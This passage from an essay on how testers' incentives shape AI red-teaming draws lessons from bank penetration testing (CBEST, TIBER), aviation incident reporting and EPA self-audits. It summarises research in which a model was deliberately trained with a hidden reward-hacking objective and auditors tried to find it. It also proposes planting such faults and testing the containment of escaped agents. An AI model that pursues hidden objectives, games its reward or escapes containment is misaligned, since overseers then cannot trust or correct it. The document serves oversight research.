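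The News International also reports that OpenAI had recently cancelled its latest model because of safety problems found during testing. The newspaper doesn't identify who found the problems or who the testing was for, so it's unclear whether red teaming for engineers found them. In contrast, none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 had led a developer to withhold a model.

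## Which arrangements reward testers for finding faults?

Red teams that work for engineers can also face pressure to find little, so sending every report to engineers would not solve the problem. Regulators in other fields have tried to change what people gain or lose from a finding. British and European financial regulators run tests without a pass mark, and US agencies are more lenient with pilots and companies that report their own mistakes. AI researchers have started planting hidden faults in models to measure how many a team misses.

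### Bank tests without a pass mark

In the persuasion model, a developer gains from an easy test because the regulator makes a yes-or-no decision. CBEST, a testing scheme that UK financial regulators have used since 2014, removes that decision. Hired testers attack a bank or another important financial firm whose security staff don't know about the test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* says CBEST is "not a pass/fail test".

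The regulator and the firm share control of the scope. The regulator names the services that matter most, and the firm proposes which systems to attack and explains its choice. They then agree on what the testers will try to do to each system, such as stealing data or stopping a service. The firm hires the testers from a list of accredited companies. The testers attack the firm's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to.

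Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the test, for example by leaving out vulnerable systems, warning the security staff or pressing for a positive report. A tester who reports a firm may lose it as a client, so this duty may deter manipulation more often than it produces complaints.

The regulator receives the test report without server names and similar details, and it can ask for the drafts. The testers also say what else they could have achieved with more time. The firm then writes a repair plan, and the regulator tracks the repairs for six months to a year or more.

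According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator uses the test results to form a view of the firm's security. A firm may therefore prefer a mild report even though the test has no pass mark.

Only participating firms saw CBEST results until 2023, when the regulators released a general summary, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times, about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as software that firms had not updated, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling.

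These results suggest that CBEST is not a lenient test. But one attack can involve many tactics, so 469 is not a count of faults, and there is no comparison with tests that have a pass mark. The summary also gives little evidence of whether CBEST finds unexpected faults, because it reports problems that several firms share and would probably omit an unusual fault at one bank.

The firms did better when they graded themselves on handling threat intelligence (information about likely attackers), beating their targets in every area. However, the testers review these scores, and handling information about attackers is a different skill from stopping them.

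### Should the supervisor run the test?

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, started a similar programme in 2016 called TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The bank also supervises financial institutions. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019), written by two of its staff, describes concerns that findings could lead to immediate supervisory measures, which might make institutions less willing "to really do a daring TIBER test". This concern is close to the suspicion about compliance testing.

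The central bank made the tests voluntary and placed its test team in a separate division from its supervisors. The supervisors got a summary and the repair plan, and could see more detailed results only at the institution's own offices. The central bank also took part in the pilot round. Testers could include a "Scenario X", which gave them more freedom to try methods that nobody had yet seen in a real attack, and so a chance to find faults that no list would include.

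By 2019, every institution in the original group had completed a test, and the authorities had decided on a second round. Hielkema and Kleijmeer credit this to trust between the participants. They contrast TIBER with CBEST, which supervisors ran to get firms to comply. However, they do not compare the two programmes' findings, and high participation doesn't show that the tests were daring.

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a European version in 2018. The current edition, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), strongly encourages authorities to keep anyone who supervises the firm off the team that oversees its test. The firm receives an attestation that it followed the rules, so it cannot fail for having weak defences. But the official who manages the test can refuse to recognise it if there are signs of foul play.

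Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required important financial institutions to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The separation from supervisors is weaker for the largest banks. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB's test team belongs to the directorate responsible for on-site inspections. The bank's supervisors are consulted about the scope and assess the results and the repair plan. The bank still chooses its testers, who must be external, but should not hire any the test manager considers unqualified.

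The guide describes a DORA test as both a learning experience for the bank and "an effective supervisory tool". Finland has kept these two roles further apart. Its central bank still provides the test managers, under an agreement with the separate financial supervisor (Buuri, 2026, *DORA and threat lead penetration testing*).

Researchers could check the Dutch concern by comparing the voluntary tests that banks took before DORA with the compulsory ones they take now, looking at how many attacks each bank allowed and how far the testers got. A simple comparison would be misleading if banks' defences had improved in the meantime. The ECB already assigns some tests to its own team and others to national teams, so it could make some of those assignments at random.

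Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a financial industry seminar, welcomes the compulsory tests and says that TIBER has improved resilience across the sector, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measured result.

An AI regulator could copy much of this. It might name the functions that matter most, such as containing agents in training, and let the developer propose the details. Testers could then imitate an agent that has escaped and see whether the staff on call stop it. The EU's AI Office would need more technical staff to oversee such tests. It would also need a separate team to run them, because the Office can recommend action against the developer. Regulators can't use a test without a pass mark to decide whether a model is safe to release, so governments that want to block dangerous models would need another test.

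### Protection for people who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked pilots to report such incidents, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power over licences, began collecting the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before it shares anything. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine or suspend them, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

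NASA has received well over a million reports and uses them to warn the industry about hazards. The reports are voluntary, so they can't show how common a mistake is or how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. The history does show that people can become more willing to report when the first reader changes from an agency that punishes them to one that doesn't.

AI employees and outside evaluators could report faults to a similar body. They would need legal protection from their confidentiality agreements, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might make the same mistake. A report about an unusual training run could easily identify the company and perhaps the employee.

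Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through regular self-checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and those found through monitoring that the law already required.

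Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations companies reported under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations tended to be minor and more often concerned missing or faulty paperwork than emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore questioned the EPA's claim that the policy was a success.

Companies may have kept quiet about their worst violations, but the pattern may also be partly due to the policy's exclusion of serious harm. Companies that check themselves carefully may also have fewer serious violations to report. Whatever the cause, the number of reports is a poor measure of how well such a policy works. An AI regulator that only counted disclosures might receive hundreds of reports of awkward chatbot answers and none about an agent that broke into another company's systems.

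To attract reports of serious faults, the regulator would have to offer more protection for more dangerous faults, at least if nobody had yet been hurt. It would also have to decide whether to protect developers who report faults found in compulsory tests. If it followed the EPA and refused, developers would have a reason to do extra testing but little reason to look hard in the required tests.

### Assigning and checking a small number of teams

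The experiment in Gujarat cut false reports by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and rechecking their work. Its auditors came from dozens of firms, but far fewer teams can test a leading AI model. Some of these teams have conflicts of interest, and a developer may have good security reasons to refuse others.

Random assignment can still work on a small scale, because it needs only two suitable teams for each job. A developer could object to a team for a stated reason, such as a competitor's investment in it, and a neutral body would draw from the rest. In a milder version, the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST tests and looks more closely at firms that don't. But the firm still picks the replacement, and Gujarat's old system also limited how long a plant could keep an auditor.

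A common fund would work even if only one team were qualified. But evaluators also depend on developers for access, so a law or contract would have to bar developers from excluding a team because of an earlier report.

Backchecks may be the easiest part to copy, as long as the developer saves an unchanged version of the model and the surrounding software. A second team can also help estimate how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including ten that the first team found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults, so the total would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy faults and miss the hard ones.

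Paying for accuracy would need more changes, because a red team that found a surprising fault would look wrong if the second team had missed it. The second team should therefore try to reproduce each reported fault as well as do its own search. A bonus could then reward confirmed faults based on how serious they are, because paying the same for every fault would encourage teams to collect dozens of trivial ones.

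### Planted faults

A backcheck can only compare two imperfect searches. If researchers plant a fault themselves, they know what a perfect search would find.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high marks from the automated systems that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, the model had learned that these systems supposedly gave higher marks to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the training data and the model's internal workings found the objective. The fourth, which could only use the model through its ordinary interface, did not.

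Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access precisely, but the result is a reason for caution about reports of no faults from testers who had only a chat window. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models covering 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. How easily testers find a behaviour depends partly on how the researchers trained it into the model.

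Readers who know a team's detection rate can judge how much to trust a clean report from it. Suppose that 40% of models have a certain kind of hidden fault, and that testers never report one that isn't there. If a team finds 30% of planted faults, a clean report from it lowers the chance of a fault only from 40% to about 32%. If the team finds 90% of them, the chance falls to about 6%. These figures hold only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They may not be, since a planted objective may leave clearer traces than one that developed by accident.

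The teams in Anthropic's exercise also knew they were looking for something. Airport security gets around this problem with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An AI regulator could similarly slip an altered copy of a model into a team's normal work. The team would have to agree beforehand that this might happen, and the developer would need to make sure nobody released the altered copy.

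Planting faults rewards thoroughness whoever reads the report, because a team that misses them looks bad. But if teams learned what kinds of faults the regulator usually planted, they could focus their search on those. The regulator would need to keep inventing new kinds and give teams credit for finding real faults too.

### Two reports from one test

Testers can also keep the exact steps of an attack private by writing a full report for the engineers and a summary for everyone else. Under TIBER, the testers' full report already goes only to the firm and the official managing the test, and the firm later writes a summary for the authorities. The ECB's framework requires the firm to explain in the summary why each important function was in or out of scope. The attestation must list any function that was in scope but not tested. De Nederlandsche Bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format*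 (2026) also has separate headings for the attacks the parties selected and those the testers carried out, so a reader can see if a selected attack was not carried out.

These documents are confidential, but an AI version would have to publish the scope and exclusions, perhaps beside the AEF-1 checklist that some evaluators already complete. In the invented case of the retailer's chatbot, the summary would have to list the refund function as untested. The client could then ask for another test without seeing the text of any attack.

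The main risk is that managers will design the test to produce a good summary. If they know that customers will read only one page, they may choose attacks that will look good on it, or leave out a difficult area and describe the exclusion vaguely. The engineers' report would then be long and detailed but cover the same easy test. To make this harder, the developer could register the scope before testing starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, and explain any later change. A regulator could also read a random sample of full reports and compare them with the summaries.

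Publishing a list of what testers left out also carries a risk, because it shows attackers where nobody has looked. A developer could give the regulator the complete list immediately and publish the sensitive items after testing those areas. In the United States, a published summary could also weaken a claim to legal privilege over the full report, so lawyers would probably advise developers to keep the published list and summary short.

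### A feasible experiment

None of these remedies shows whether the intended reader changes what a red team finds. A practical version of the ideal experiment from the introduction could test this without access to a leading model. Researchers could build a shopping chatbot on a freely available model, connect it to a fake order database, and plant 12 faults in the model, the refund function and the instructions for staff. Ordinary security companies could provide the testers.

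The researchers would pair teams of similar skill. A coin toss would determine which team's report in each pair goes to engineers who will repair the chatbot and which goes to an official who will decide whether to certify it. Both readers should really do those jobs in the study, so that nobody has to deceive the testers. Every team would get the same fee, the same access and five days to work, and the researchers would record everything it did.

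| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| Easier tests | Planted faults found, parts of the system attacked, and time spent on each |
| Safer wording | Severity ratings compared with those of judges who don't know the reader, and faults that appear in the records but not in the report |
| Fewer surprises | Real faults that the researchers had not planted or predicted, and that another team can reproduce |

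The researchers needed the records to tell whether a team had missed a fault or had found it but been too cautious to report it.

A fairly small study would be enough. Suppose teams find six of the 12 faults on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 faults, the study would need about 56 teams without pairing. Good pairing could reduce this to about 30. With two people per team at an assumed $1,500 a day each, the testers would cost about $450,000.

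In a second round, half the pairs would keep the fixed scope. In each of the other pairs, both teams would negotiate the scope with the same manager, who would earn a bonus if the chatbot got its certificate. If the reader made a difference only in the pairs that negotiated, regulators should concentrate on who sets the scope. If it also made a difference under the fixed scope, they would need to change the testers' incentives, for example with planted faults or backchecks.

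Testers would know they were in a study, and no company's launch would depend on their findings. Both facts would probably make the effect smaller than in real work, so finding a clear difference would be stronger evidence than finding none.
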